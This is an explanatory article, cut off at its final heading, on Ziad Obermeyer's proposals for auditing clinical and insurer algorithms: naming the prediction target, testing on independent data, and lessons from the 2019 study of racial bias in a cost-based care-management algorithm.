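# Ziad Obermeyer's views on regulating and auditing clinical and payer algorithms

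## Ziad Obermeyer, the 2019 study and the agencies involved

Ziad Obermeyer is an emergency physician and an associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies machine learning in medicine. He became widely known for a 2019 paper with Powers and colleagues, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The paper examined a commercial algorithm that health systems across the United States used to pick patients for extra care, and showed that it gave Black patients the same scores as considerably healthier White patients. Since then, Obermeyer has worked with federal regulators and state attorneys general, and has told Congress how the government should oversee such tools.

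Clinical algorithms help doctors and hospitals decide who gets a test, a treatment or a place in a program. Payer algorithms, which overlap with clinical ones, help insurers and public programs allocate services, or approve and deny coverage. Because of what he and his colleagues found in 2019, Obermeyer wants developers of both to state exactly what their products predict, outsiders to test those predictions on fresh data, and public programs to pay only for products that deliver value.

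### An emergency physician's case for AI

Obermeyer's interest in prediction comes from the emergency department. He told the podcast The Other 80 that trainees learn a short list of conditions they must never miss, including heart attack, and that doctors still miss heart attacks. In a TIME profile, he said he would go home after shifts worrying that he should have kept a patient in the hospital. He has practiced in academic hospitals in Boston and at a small hospital on the Navajo Nation in Arizona.

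He has also built organizations that supply medical data. In 2020 he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that gives algorithm developers access to records such as electrocardiograms and digital pathology, and tests finished algorithms. In 2021 he launched Nightingale Open Science, a nonprofit with $6 million in funding that builds datasets with hospitals for researchers. He therefore has a company in the field whose oversight he writes about, a connection he disclosed to the Senate.

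Obermeyer is an optimist about medical AI, and his favorite example is sudden cardiac death. In his written testimony to the Senate, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* (Obermeyer, 2024), he put the toll at 300,000 people a year in the United States. Many of these deaths could be prevented by an implanted defibrillator, which shocks the heart out of a fatal rhythm. But doctors miss most of the people who will die, and up to a third of the patients who do get a defibrillator never need it. With colleagues in the United States and Sweden, Obermeyer trained an AI system to predict the risk from the waveform of an electrocardiogram, which records the heart's electrical activity. He told the senators that the system performs far better than current methods, but he gave no accuracy figures and described the lives saved as potential.

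Better prediction appeals to Obermeyer because it could both improve care and cut costs, since the same model that identifies missed patients also identifies wasted devices. He makes similar arguments about testing for heart attack and about mammograms. He thought using the algorithm in the 2019 study to rank patients was a good idea, but that the developers had trained it to predict the wrong thing.

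### How cost came to stand in for need

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programs, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help coordinating their care. The programs are expensive, so hospitals use an algorithm to decide who gets a place, on the assumption that the patients with the greatest future needs will benefit most.

An algorithm of this kind learns from past records to predict one variable, called its label or training target. No dataset has a column for "future health needs," so the developer used total medical spending in the following year as a proxy. The choice was understandable because sick people generally cost more, the programs aim partly to save money, and the rest of the industry was doing the same. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the 10 most widely used algorithms, it judged their accuracy by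 how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues could check the consequences because they had access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and training target, as well as the patients' later outcomes. Outside researchers rarely get such data. The data covered 49,618 insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically flagged for the program anyone who scored above the 97th percentile, and referred anyone above the 55th to a primary care doctor for consideration.

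The test they applied was calibration. A score R is calibrated between two groups for some outcome Y if patients with the same score go on to have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

The result of an audit depends entirely on which outcome it measures. The algorithm did well when the outcome was cost. At the median score, Black patients had costs of $5,147 the next year and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close at the top of the range. An auditor who checked the software against cost, the outcome it was trained to predict, would have found little wrong with it.

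When the outcome was health, however, Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Diagnosis counts can miss illness in patients who do not see a doctor, but laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia, as well as higher cholesterol.

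Both results can be true because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. They had fewer surgical admissions and specialist visits, but more spending on emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues could not separate the causes in their own data, but they listed possible causes from earlier research, including barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, discrimination, and mistrust of doctors. The algorithm did not take race as an input, but its ranking still reflected the difference in spending because it predicted costs accurately.

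### What a different label changed

To measure how much the label mattered, the team trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, changing only the variable each one predicted. They then looked at the patients each algorithm placed at or above the 97th percentile of risk.

| Label | Black patients in the high-risk group | Share of all costs in that group | Share of all active chronic conditions in that group |
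|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospitalizations) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Switching from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The health-based algorithm was worse at finding expensive patients, but that is a drawback only if the goal is to find them. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would gain from the program, which a hospital with limited places would want to know.

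A more famous number from the paper comes from a separate exercise. Using the original scores, the researchers swapped healthier White patients just above the cutoff for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically flagged group rose from 17.7 percent to 46.5 percent. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rightly cautions that this is a modeled result from a single institution and not the measured effect of a correction. But Sánchez also describes it as the result of replacing cost with a measure of illness as the label, which is the separate experiment in the table. The 46.5 percent figure shows how far the original ranking was from treating equally sick patients equally. It does not predict what a retrained algorithm would achieve.

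Doctors had the final say on enrollment, but they did little to correct the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have made that share 18.3 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Enrolling the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2 percent.

### The rebuilt algorithm and the dispute over continued use

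The researchers contacted the manufacturer only after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 commercially insured patients, and confirmed the result. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then tried replacing the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost, while keeping the existing model and inputs. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions.

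Obermeyer and his co-authors did this work unpaid and offered the same help to others, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the study. The paper does not name the company, which Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon later identified as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group.

It is much less clear what happened to the repaired version. In the TIME profile, Obermeyer sounded satisfied with his work with developers, saying "we undid a lot of that bias." He was gloomier at a hearing on February 8, 2024, transcribed in the Senate Finance Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Health Care* (2026). He testified that he did not know whether the company was selling the rebuilt algorithm or the original. He said that none of the companies with similar products had publicly disavowed them, and that he had "seen no evidence that they have been taken out of use." In his written testimony, he went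 further and stated that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today."

The spoken version is safer to rely on. The 84 percent reduction shows that the repair worked on the company's data, and the 2019 paper described a wider rollout only as a goal. The companies' silence does not settle the matter, because outsiders could not tell a vendor that had quietly changed its label from one that had changed nothing.

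The number of people affected is also uncertain, and people often confuse the available estimates. The 2019 paper cites industry estimates that tools of this kind are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year. At the hearing, Obermeyer gave a figure of up to 150 million a year for the family of cost-predicting algorithms, which he described as the estimate at the time of the study. Wyden lowered that figure to account for the one repaired product and asked whether it would be fair to say that 100 million patients were facing discrimination today. Obermeyer answered that he believed the algorithms were still in use, and neither accepted nor rejected the number. Moments later, Wyden wrongly told arriving colleagues that 100 million was the witness's judgment. The paper's 200 million covers everyone the tools score, including many healthy people who would not qualify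 for a program under any label, so it is not a count of people who lost a place in one.

Obermeyer returned to the subject on June 23, 2026, in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast episode from the health policy organization KFF about how far the health care industry has come since the study. In its summary, KFF stresses that AI can analyze data with remarkable precision, but that the context around the data determines whether the result is useful and fair. The 2019 algorithm illustrates this, since it predicted spending accurately and the problem was why the spending was low.

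### Who oversees what

No federal agency had to approve that algorithm before hospitals used it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, which broadly means its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Peter Shen of Siemens Healthineers, a medical technology company, described a typical example to the Senate Finance Committee, FDA-cleared software that measures parts of a patient's brain on an MRI scan and compares them with a normal range. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, and oversees Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes. It sets conditions for the hospitals and private insurers that take part, and decides what Medicare will pay for. Health systems choose their own software, and when the FDA does not regulate a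 tool, their own vetting may be the only check before it is used on patients.

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 can put a care-management score outside the FDA's reach. The Act removed several kinds of software from the definition of a medical device, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility. The statute's examples include population health management and analyzing past claims to predict future use of care. This is close to what the algorithm in the 2019 study did, which was to predict the next year's spending from a year of insurance claims. But hospitals were using this administrative prediction to decide which sick people got help.

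An insurer's coverage tool can avoid FDA review in a similar way. The same list of examples includes determining eligibility for health benefits, and an insurer can say that its software informs payment decisions and leaves diagnosis and treatment to the doctor. The distinction may not matter much to the patient, since a refusal to pay for a nursing home stay often ends it. Either kind of tool could still come under FDA review if its maker marketed it for diagnosing or treating patients, because the legal test depends on intended use.

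CMS has more direct power over insurers, at least within Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private companies provide. Its rules let these plans use algorithms, but require them to consider each patient's circumstances and to have a medical professional review each determination of medical necessity. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy at Stanford who testified alongside Obermeyer, said the rule left open what meaningful human review would involve. Wyden said the wider Department of Health and Human Services, which contains both the FDA and CMS, did not "really oversee the use of these systems".

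That leaves a lot to hospitals, but Mello told the senators that most health care organizations lacked robust processes for vetting AI tools. Mark Sendak of Duke University, another witness, said that most did not have the money, staff or technical infrastructure to do it. Sánchez reviews the case of the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed it before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers tested it across 38,455 hospitalizations, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88 percent of its alerts were false alarms.

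## Saying plainly what an algorithm predicts

Obermeyer wants the law to guarantee that hospitals can find out what a product predicts, even if they cannot test it. His first demand is that developers name the exact variable. If a product predicts cost, its developer could not tell buyers that it predicts "health risks" or "health needs," as he said many were doing. In his written testimony, he proposed making this a condition for payment by public programs. In later answers to Wyden, which the Senate Finance Committee printed with the hearing, he also asked Congress to require it before anyone uses a tool in patient care.

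The word "cost" alone would be too vague, since predicting total costs and predicting avoidable costs selected noticeably different groups of patients in the 2019 experiment. A useful statement would be something like "total medical spending over the next 12 months."

Insurers and doctors also use the word "risk" differently. The Society of Actuaries called its evaluation of cost predictors a study of "risk scoring models," which is accurate for an actuary, since the risk is financial. A doctor who sees a high risk score will probably think the patient is about to get sicker. Obermeyer's rule would forbid a developer from selling a cost predictor as a risk score, even if the developer didn't mean to deceive anybody.

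### Ideal and actual targets

*Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021), a guide for health care executives, technical teams and regulators, defines the terms behind this demand. An algorithm's ideal target is what it should predict to serve the decision it informs, and its actual target is the variable it does predict. Label choice bias arises when the actual target is a distorted stand-in for the ideal one. The distortion must be uneven to do this kind of harm, because if spending understated everyone's needs by the same proportion, the ranking of patients would not change.

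The guide gives examples from work with hospitals, insurers and government agencies:

| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for care management | Health needs and benefit from the program | Total cost of care | Health systems spend less on Black patients with the same needs |
| Emergency room triage | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating of urgency and the resources the patient will probably use | Resource use varies with race and insurance |
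| Predicting missed appointments | Voluntary no-shows | All no-shows | Some patients face more barriers to getting there |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code sent to an insurer | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital's billing and the patient's insurance |
| Grading knee arthritis | Severity of the arthritis | Severity a radiologist sees on an X-ray | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

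An algorithm can also fail one group of patients even when it predicts the right thing. A pulse oximeter measures how much light the skin absorbs, and an algorithm uses the reading to estimate blood oxygen, which is what the doctor wants to know. But the devices perform poorly in Black patients, and Obermeyer and colleagues think this is likely because developers trained the algorithm mostly on White patients.

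Better data could fix the oximeter, but training a cost predictor on more records of unequal spending would only help it predict unequal spending.

In the experience of Obermeyer and his co-authors, label choice bias is far more common than the oximeter's problem. They had worked with dozens of organizations by 2021, but these were not a random sample of the industry.

### Why accuracy checks miss the problem

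The case for naming the target rests on an argument that can be set out in four steps:

1. An algorithm predicts a specific variable in a specific dataset, whatever its developers hope that variable represents.
2. The convenient variables in health data often record the care people received, which depends on their access to care as well as on how sick they were.
3. Accuracy checks compare the predictions with that same variable, so an algorithm can pass them for every group and still rank patients wrongly by need.
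4. Therefore a person has to state the ideal target and compare the algorithm's scores with the best available measures of it.

The Playbook illustrates how literally algorithms follow instructions with a borrowed joke about a genie who hears a man wish to be rich and starts calling him Rich. The developers of the 2019 algorithm asked it to predict cost, and it did so well, so checking its predictions against cost revealed little. No automated test can choose the ideal target, because that depends on what the hospital is trying to achieve.

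The second step is the most open to dispute because it is a claim about what is usually true of health data. The evidence for it is strong in care management. For triage, Obermeyer and his co-authors report that the existing method caught critical conditions much better in White patients than in Black patients at one large academic medical center. For most of the other examples, the guide gives good reasons to suspect bias but no measurements.

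### What developers could keep secret

A vendor can state what its algorithm predicts while revealing very little about how the product works. Obermeyer told the senators that his approach would not require "opening the black box" and would protect trade secrets. A vendor would not have to publish its code, list its inputs or hand over its training data.

Checking an algorithm's inputs can mislead an inspector. The 2019 algorithm did not use race, so someone looking for a race variable might have cleared it. Obermeyer and colleagues also argue that when an algorithm has the right target, developers may want to include race or zip code because these variables can improve its predictions.

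A hospital that knew only a pulse oximeter's target would have no warning of the device's problem. The Playbook advises buyers to ask vendors which patients' data an algorithm was trained on. In his Senate proposals, Obermeyer relied on independent testing to catch such failures, so he did not need vendors to disclose their training data as well.

Sendak's experience at Duke suggests that companies can accept disclosure, though they might still object that any disclosure helps their competitors. He told the Senate Finance Committee that his team had incubated four companies, and that every Duke algorithm companies had licensed had a published "model facts" label. These labels resemble nutrition labels and describe much more than what an algorithm predicts.

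### The naviHealth case

Insurers' coverage decisions are a harder test of the idea. naviHealth sells AI services that help insurers decide whether to keep paying for a patient's nursing home stay. UnitedHealthcare, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, bought the company in 2020. In his written testimony, Obermeyer cited a 2023 investigation by the health news outlet STAT into insurers' use of AI to deny claims.

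At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts said journalists had found that UnitedHealthcare pressured employees to follow naviHealth's algorithm strictly, and that they systematically denied nursing care, even against doctors' orders. She asked Obermeyer about the dangers of relying solely on algorithms for such decisions.

Obermeyer said that AI learns from historical data. Millions of past records would include privileged people with great insurance who probably stayed in nursing homes longer than they should have, and vulnerable people with poor insurance who had to leave too early. Instead of undoing this problem, he said, the AI "reinforces it and encodes it as policy."

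The reported facts concern how the insurer used the tool, while Obermeyer's account of what it had learned was an inference from how such systems generally work. He did not tell the senators what variable the tool predicted, who was in its training data or whether its errors differed between groups. His inference is plausible, because past stays are an obvious source of data for a tool that estimates how long patients need to stay. But he had much stronger evidence in 2019, when he could compare an algorithm's scores with patients' health.

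He also described the mechanism in two ways. His answer to Warren implies a tool that learned from how long patients stayed. His written testimony describes AI repeating, "at scale, forever," the denials that people had made in the past, often unjustly. A tool that predicts length of stay could cut off a patient because similar patients had left early, even if no insurer had ever refused those patients anything, whereas a tool that predicts denials would copy the judgments of earlier reviewers. Under Obermeyer's rule, the vendor would have to say which kind it was selling.

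Saying plainly what an algorithm predicts would help a patient's doctor contest a decision. If the doctor knew that a discharge date was only the average for similar past patients, she could explain why this patient needed longer. It would help an employee much less if his manager had told him to follow the algorithm.

Obermeyer did not want insurers to give up on such tools. He told Warren that a well-designed one could use a patient's X-ray, the public transportation in her neighborhood and the layout of her house to reach a "far better judgment than a doctor" about whether she needed to be in a nursing home. He offered no study to support this, and he listed only inputs, which by his own argument matter less than the target. A tool trained to predict past stays would still predict past stays if developers added data about patients' homes.

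The ideal target here is something like whether a patient can live safely at home without help. The Playbook mentions a mobility score that hospitals use to decide where patients should go after discharge, and warns that poor mobility has a larger effect on people with low incomes. Obermeyer's interest in houses and bus routes makes sense for the same reason. But a developer would also need to know how each patient would have done without the nursing home, and the records show only what happened after the care the patient received. If someone stayed six weeks and never fell, the stay might have kept them safe, or they might have been safe at home without it.

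### Who chooses the ideal target?

Obermeyer generally advises predicting patients' health rather than doctors' past decisions. For defibrillators, that means predicting who will have a fatal heart rhythm rather than who gets a device today. Few people would dispute that target, but in other cases the choice of target is contestable, and Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal target "embodies our value system."

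Obermeyer and his colleagues suggest starting from the decision the algorithm will inform. A place in a care-management program is expensive, and giving it to one patient means another goes without, so the algorithm has to rank needs accurately. In emergency triage, a quick assessment is cheap, and the worst mistake is to leave a critically ill patient waiting. They defined the target for triage by asking emergency physicians and experienced nurses which conditions they would not want to miss. They then worked with doctors and data scientists to turn the list into diagnoses, lab results and outcomes recorded in medical records.

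This worked because everyone involved wanted the same thing, but an insurer and a patient about to lose her nursing home bed may want different things. The Playbook recommends consulting a broad set of people, including patients, and describes a health plan that formed such a committee to guide its use of algorithms. A committee can discuss such conflicts, but someone still has to make the decision when its members disagree.

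When Senator Ben Cardin of Maryland asked who should set the rules, Obermeyer replied that "every AI is a snowflake," so no single guideline could cover them all. He wanted developers to be transparent about what their algorithms predicted so that anyone could judge whether it was a good thing to predict. This answer works reasonably well for disclosure, because people can agree that a product predicts cost even if they disagree about what it ought to predict. But they have to resolve that disagreement to finish an audit for label choice bias, because the auditor has to pick a measure of the ideal target.

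Every available measure of health is itself a proxy. Even blood pressure readings, like diagnoses, exist only for people who come in for care. Obermeyer and his co-authors concede this but maintain that the health measures they used are much less biased than cost, and they recommend checking an algorithm against as many measures as possible. This protects against the flaws of any one measure but helps less when all of them miss the same people. In the 2019 study, missing diagnoses among Black patients would probably have made the gap in illness look smaller than it was, so this objection does little to weaken the main result.

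Sometimes an organization can collect better data. One of the Playbook's partners wanted to find people with high blood sugar and offer them diet and exercise programs. It trained an algorithm only on patients who had taken the test, whereas the usual approach would treat untested patients as if their blood sugar were low. It then used the algorithm to estimate the risk of untested patients and planned to send home-testing kits to those at highest risk. In preliminary results, the algorithm disproportionately picked out patients of color and people in lower-income neighborhoods.

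### Language models have no single target

The four-step argument assumes that a developer picked a variable from a dataset, which does not describe a general-purpose language model well. Such a model first learns to predict the next piece of text, and developers then train it further to give answers that people or automated graders prefer. A vendor could truthfully declare all of this without helping a hospital judge whether the model's advice on nursing home stays matches patients' needs.

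Peter Shen made a related distinction at the 2024 hearing. He said that the maker of an FDA-regulated product has to declare the product's purpose, but that generative AI needs separate consideration. The Playbook defines an algorithm as quantitative information presented to a decision-maker. That definition fits a risk score much better than it fits a written summary of a patient's record.

The idea can still work if a declaration is made for each use. An insurer that asks a language model to recommend approval or denial could state what the recommendation should track, such as whether the patient could manage safely at home, and someone could then test the answers against that. This fits the Playbook's principle that the ideal target depends on the decision. But it would shift much of the responsibility from the developer to the insurer or hospital that wrote the instructions, whereas Obermeyer's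 Senate proposals placed the duty on developers. The vendor would also have no single variable to name, so the simplest part of his demand would be lost.

### The federal labeling rule and its repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required some developers to disclose much more than Obermeyer asked for. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the certification program for electronic health record software. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), if certified software offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, users must be able to see 31 "source attributes," and developers must apply risk management to the tool. The attributes cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs and how the developer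 will monitor it.

Obermeyer's demand is shorter than HTI-1's requirements, but it would also restrict how companies market their products. It would cover more software too, because HTI-1 applied to certified record software and not to the software insurers run on their own computers.

ONC decided in October 2026 to scrap both requirements, effective December 28. The new rule, HTI-5, is part of a wider push for deregulation. Its text, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that removing burdensome requirements will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had significantly scaled back the overhaul it proposed in December 2025, but it still cut the AI labels. The projected savings in Pennic (2026), *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in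 Health IT Compliance*, are for the whole rule, which also removes 14 certification criteria, so they do not show what the labels cost.

One of ONC's reasons was that clinicians rarely opened the labels while caring for patients. This matters for Obermeyer's proposal because a disclosure will not change what a hospital buys if nobody reads it. The Playbook inadvertently illustrates the problem with an imaginary manager who calls a product a "risk engine" and cannot say what it predicts, even though the answer is in the developer's promotional materials.

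But most public comments opposed removing the labels, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the labels mainly served the hospital teams that buy software and oversee its safety. Sendak had similarly told senators in 2024 that a label for clinicians did not contain what a committee needed to make a purchasing decision. Low readership among doctors justifies writing them a shorter label, but not taking the information away from purchasing teams.

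Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their contracts and to ask for them again whenever the vendor updates the model. A large academic center might manage that, but a small hospital with no data scientists will struggle to negotiate 31 items with every vendor. It could still ask each vendor to state in a sentence what its product predicts.

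## Testing an algorithm's outputs on independent data

A vendor can truthfully say that its product predicts heart attacks even if it predicts them badly, or predicts them well only in some patients. To address this problem, Obermeyer's second requirement, proposed in his written testimony, is to check an algorithm's predictions in "a completely independent dataset," both overall and in groups that discrimination law protects. He told the Senate Finance Committee that third parties should run the test so that nobody would have to take a developer's word for the result.

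The data have to be new because an algorithm can learn quirks of the records it trained on. At one hospital, for example, it might learn that patients who get a portable X-ray tend to be sicker, which may not be true at another hospital. Obermeyer wanted test data diverse enough to reflect most of the American population, "not just the ivory tower," and he suggested comparing Black with White patients and urban with rural ones.

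Many organizations lack the data for such comparisons. When records omit race, Obermeyer and colleagues suggest estimating it from surnames and addresses, a method that works for group averages but is much less reliable for individuals. Sendak told the senators in 2024 that there were almost no empirical studies of disability bias in algorithms then in use.

### Leaving the black box closed

To run an output-based audit, the auditor takes old patient records and gives the algorithm only what a hospital would have known by a chosen date. The auditor then compares the algorithm's score for each patient with what happened to that patient after that date.

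This is why Obermeyer thinks nobody needs to examine an algorithm's inner workings to audit it. In his testimony he listed several possible causes of bias, including technical faults, unrepresentative training data and explicit corrections for race. An inspector reading the code would have to look for each cause, but comparing predictions with real outcomes should reveal any bias that distorted the predictions, whatever its cause. The auditor would have to supply the input data and so would learn which data the software uses, but how the software weighs them could stay secret.

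Testing on independent data may not reveal that an algorithm only predicts what doctors already suspect. Amol Navathe, a physician and health economist at the University of Pennsylvania, illustrated this weakness in Knowledge at Wharton's *man vs machine can an algorithm be better than a doctor*. An algorithm could learn to predict sepsis from a doctor having just ordered antibiotics and blood cultures. It would then warn the doctor about an infection she already suspected. It could still do very well on independent data, because doctors at other hospitals place the same orders for the same reason.

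Anyone who read the list of inputs would probably notice the problem. An auditor who saw only the outputs could notice it too, but would have to check when each alert came and discount those that came after the doctor had acted. Auditing the outputs alone can therefore work, as long as the auditor knows how doctors will use the score.

### A worked audit

Under the Playbook's definition of fairness, two people with the same score should have the same basic needs, whatever their race or other sensitive attributes. This is the calibration test from the 2019 study, with the ideal target as the outcome. To apply it, the auditor sorts patients into bands by score and plots each group's average need in each band.

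Suppose, using invented numbers, that an auditor tests a care-management algorithm on 20,000 patients. The vendor has honestly stated that the algorithm predicts total medical spending over the next 12 months. Group A has worse access to care than group B, and the hospital enrolls patients with scores in the top 5 percent.

| Score band | Next-year cost, group A | Next-year cost, group B | Chronic conditions, group A | Chronic conditions, group B |
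|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45th to 55th percentile | $5,100 | $5,000 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 80th to 90th percentile | $11,800 | $12,000 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| Top 5 percent | $30,300 | $30,000 | 5.2 | 4.0 |

The algorithm passes the test on cost, since the two groups' average costs are within 2 percent of each other in every band. It fails on illness because patients in group A have about 30 percent more chronic conditions than patients in group B with similar scores, so they have to be sicker to get the same help.

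The auditor should also ask whether chance could explain the gap. Say the top band contains 150 patients from group A and 850 from group B, and the number of conditions has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each group. The standard error of the difference is then

2.5 × √(1/150 + 1/850) ≈ 0.22

The gap is 1.2 conditions, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.8 to 1.6. Chance is a very unlikely explanation.

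This example shows that what Obermeyer told the Senate is ambiguous. He described the test as measuring accuracy "on a transparently stated target," and the imaginary product would pass that test easily. But he also said the question was whether an algorithm predicts "what it's supposed to predict," and the product doesn't do that if the hospital wants to find the sickest patients. An auditor would catch the problem only under the second reading, which requires testing against illness as well as cost.

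Measures other than equal needs at equal scores are also worth checking. For emergency triage, Obermeyer and his co-authors pay particular attention to how often an algorithm misses a critical condition in each group. If the condition is more common in one group, a perfectly calibrated score can still miss a larger share of cases in the other. An auditor who reports only one of these measures could overlook a serious problem.

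### Why a drug trial shows more

When Senator Bill Cassidy asked how to regulate medical AI, Obermeyer compared it to drug regulation. A manufacturer must tell the FDA which primary outcome its drug is supposed to improve, then show the improvement rigorously, usually in a randomized trial. An AI developer would likewise state what its algorithm predicts, and someone would test the predictions on new data.

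The first half of the comparison works well. Declaring a target stops a developer from searching through many outcomes after the test and advertising whichever looks best, just as declaring a primary outcome stops a drug company from doing so.

The second half is weaker because the two tests measure different things. A drug trial compares patients who receive a drug with similar patients who do not, so it can show that the drug made them better. An accuracy test compares predictions with events that have already happened, without changing anyone's care. An algorithm could predict kidney failure perfectly and still help no one if doctors ignored it or had no treatment to offer. The equivalent of a drug trial would be to give the algorithm to some doctors or hospitals at random and see whether their patients did better.

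Obermeyer had co-written an article that asked for something closer to this five years earlier. Parikh, Obermeyer and Navathe (2019), in *Regulation of predictive analytics in medicine*, argued that advanced algorithms should meet accepted standards of clinical benefit, as drugs do. They also called for prospective testing, which follows patients forward in time. They proposed five standards, which Axios' *Scientists call for rules on evaluating predictive AI in medicine* (2019) summarized:

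1. The FDA should rigorously validate meaningful endpoints, such as survival or the number of misdiagnoses.
2. Regulators should choose appropriate benchmarks. One example was Viz.AI, stroke-detection software that the FDA approved after it proved faster than specialist radiologists at finding strokes on scans.
3. Developers should specify the inputs so that results are reliable across institutions, and should train on broadly representative populations.
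4. Regulators should consider what interventions would follow from an algorithm's findings.
5. Auditors should keep checking algorithms after the FDA clears them, including for bias that appears only once many patients are involved.

The second standard raises the question of what the algorithm should be compared with. Glickman (2019), in *Rise of the Machines in Cancer and Other Areas of Health Care*, a University of Pennsylvania summary of the article, says regulators should find out whether a doctor using the algorithm does better than either the doctor or the algorithm alone. Records that predate the algorithm can't show this, because no doctors were using it yet.

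Obermeyer's 2024 testing requirement is less demanding than the 2019 list. It still addresses varied populations, and he supported monitoring when Cassidy asked about updates. But a product could pass without evidence that patients lived longer or avoided a misdiagnosis. His written testimony does not cite the 2019 article or explain the difference. His payment proposal partly addresses patient outcomes, because it would set prices by the value of the health gained.

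An accuracy test is a practical first requirement because it uses existing records, while a trial has to recruit patients and wait for results. Navathe also warned that demanding trial-type evidence very early in development would stifle innovation, although he wanted products to meet the same standards as drugs once they were ready. An accuracy test alone can reveal a lot, as it did for the Epic Sepsis Model.

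How well accuracy indicates benefit depends on what happens after the prediction. Finding the right patients for defibrillators would probably save lives, although the newly identified patients might differ from those who get the devices now. A care-management algorithm could choose exactly the sickest people, and the extra appointments could still do little for them.

Other researchers have continued to press for the stricter standard. TechTarget's *Researchers Call for Outcome-Centric Approach to Health AI Regulation* describes an article in a leading medical journal by researchers at the University of California, San Diego, who wanted developers to show how their tools affect patient outcomes. The cardiologist Eric Topol, commenting to Axios on the 2019 proposals, warned that an algorithm "can actually have no benefit."

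### Four steps for a health system

The 2021 Playbook describes what a hospital or insurer can do about bias without waiting for a regulator. Obermeyer and colleagues divide the work into four steps:

1. Inventory. List every algorithm in use or development, including simple scores. Staff may not realize they are using one, so the guide recommends open-ended interviews and searching the records system for words such as "score" and "risk."
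2. Screen. Write down the ideal and actual target of each algorithm, decide which mismatches are most likely to cause bias, and audit those products first.
3. Retrain or suspend. Train the algorithm again on a label closer to the ideal target, or collect better data. If neither works well enough, stop using it.
4. Prevent. Give staff a safe way to report concerns, document each algorithm's performance by group, and schedule repeat audits.

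The guide also tells organizations to name a steward, a senior executive who is responsible for the inventory and works with a committee that includes clinicians, data scientists and members of affected communities. This is sensible because a hospital's algorithms may belong to many departments, and each department can assume another has checked them. The steward has to be senior because they may need to switch off a product that a department likes.

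The third step is hardest for a hospital that bought its software. According to the guide, a vendor may not let customers change the label, which leaves the hospital to negotiate, find another product or do without.

In 2021 Obermeyer and his co-authors suggested that "some organizations" consider outside auditors. By 2024 he wanted Congress to require evaluation on third-party data before anyone used a tool in patient care. This requirement would avoid relying on hospitals to investigate products they have already paid for, but it would not replace hospitals' own checks.

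### What a small hospital can test

Sendak told Cassidy that third-party testing was "necessary but not sufficient," because hospitals differ and each one needs to govern its own AI. In written answers to the Senate Finance Committee, he recommended that a hospital first test a product on its own past data and then run a "silent trial," in which the software scores current patients but nobody acts on the scores.

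Large health systems can do this. *Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* describes how UW Health validates predictive models, including those it buys from vendors, on its own live data and has clinicians review them against appropriate target labels. But Cassidy told Sendak that "the small little rural hospital isn't going to do it."

He has a point about statistics as well as staff. A hospital one-tenth the size of the one in the worked audit would have 15 patients from group A and 85 from group B in its top band. If the true gap were the same 1.2 conditions, the confidence interval would run from about −0.2 to 2.6. The hospital could not rule out chance, even though its patients faced the same bias.

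Sendak proposed a national network of expert centers to support hospitals with fewer resources. He modeled it partly on the 62 regional centers that Congress funded to help providers adopt electronic records. Ten small hospitals that pooled their results through such a center could match the larger hospital's sample size, if their patients and records were similar enough to combine.

A small hospital could still check some things on its own, such as whether the software is reading the right fields and how many alerts it sends per shift. Mello argued that hospitals are best placed to find problems in how a tool fits into their staff's work. An outside laboratory would not know, for example, that a hospital's only night nurse was too busy to answer the alerts.

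### Updates and continuous monitoring

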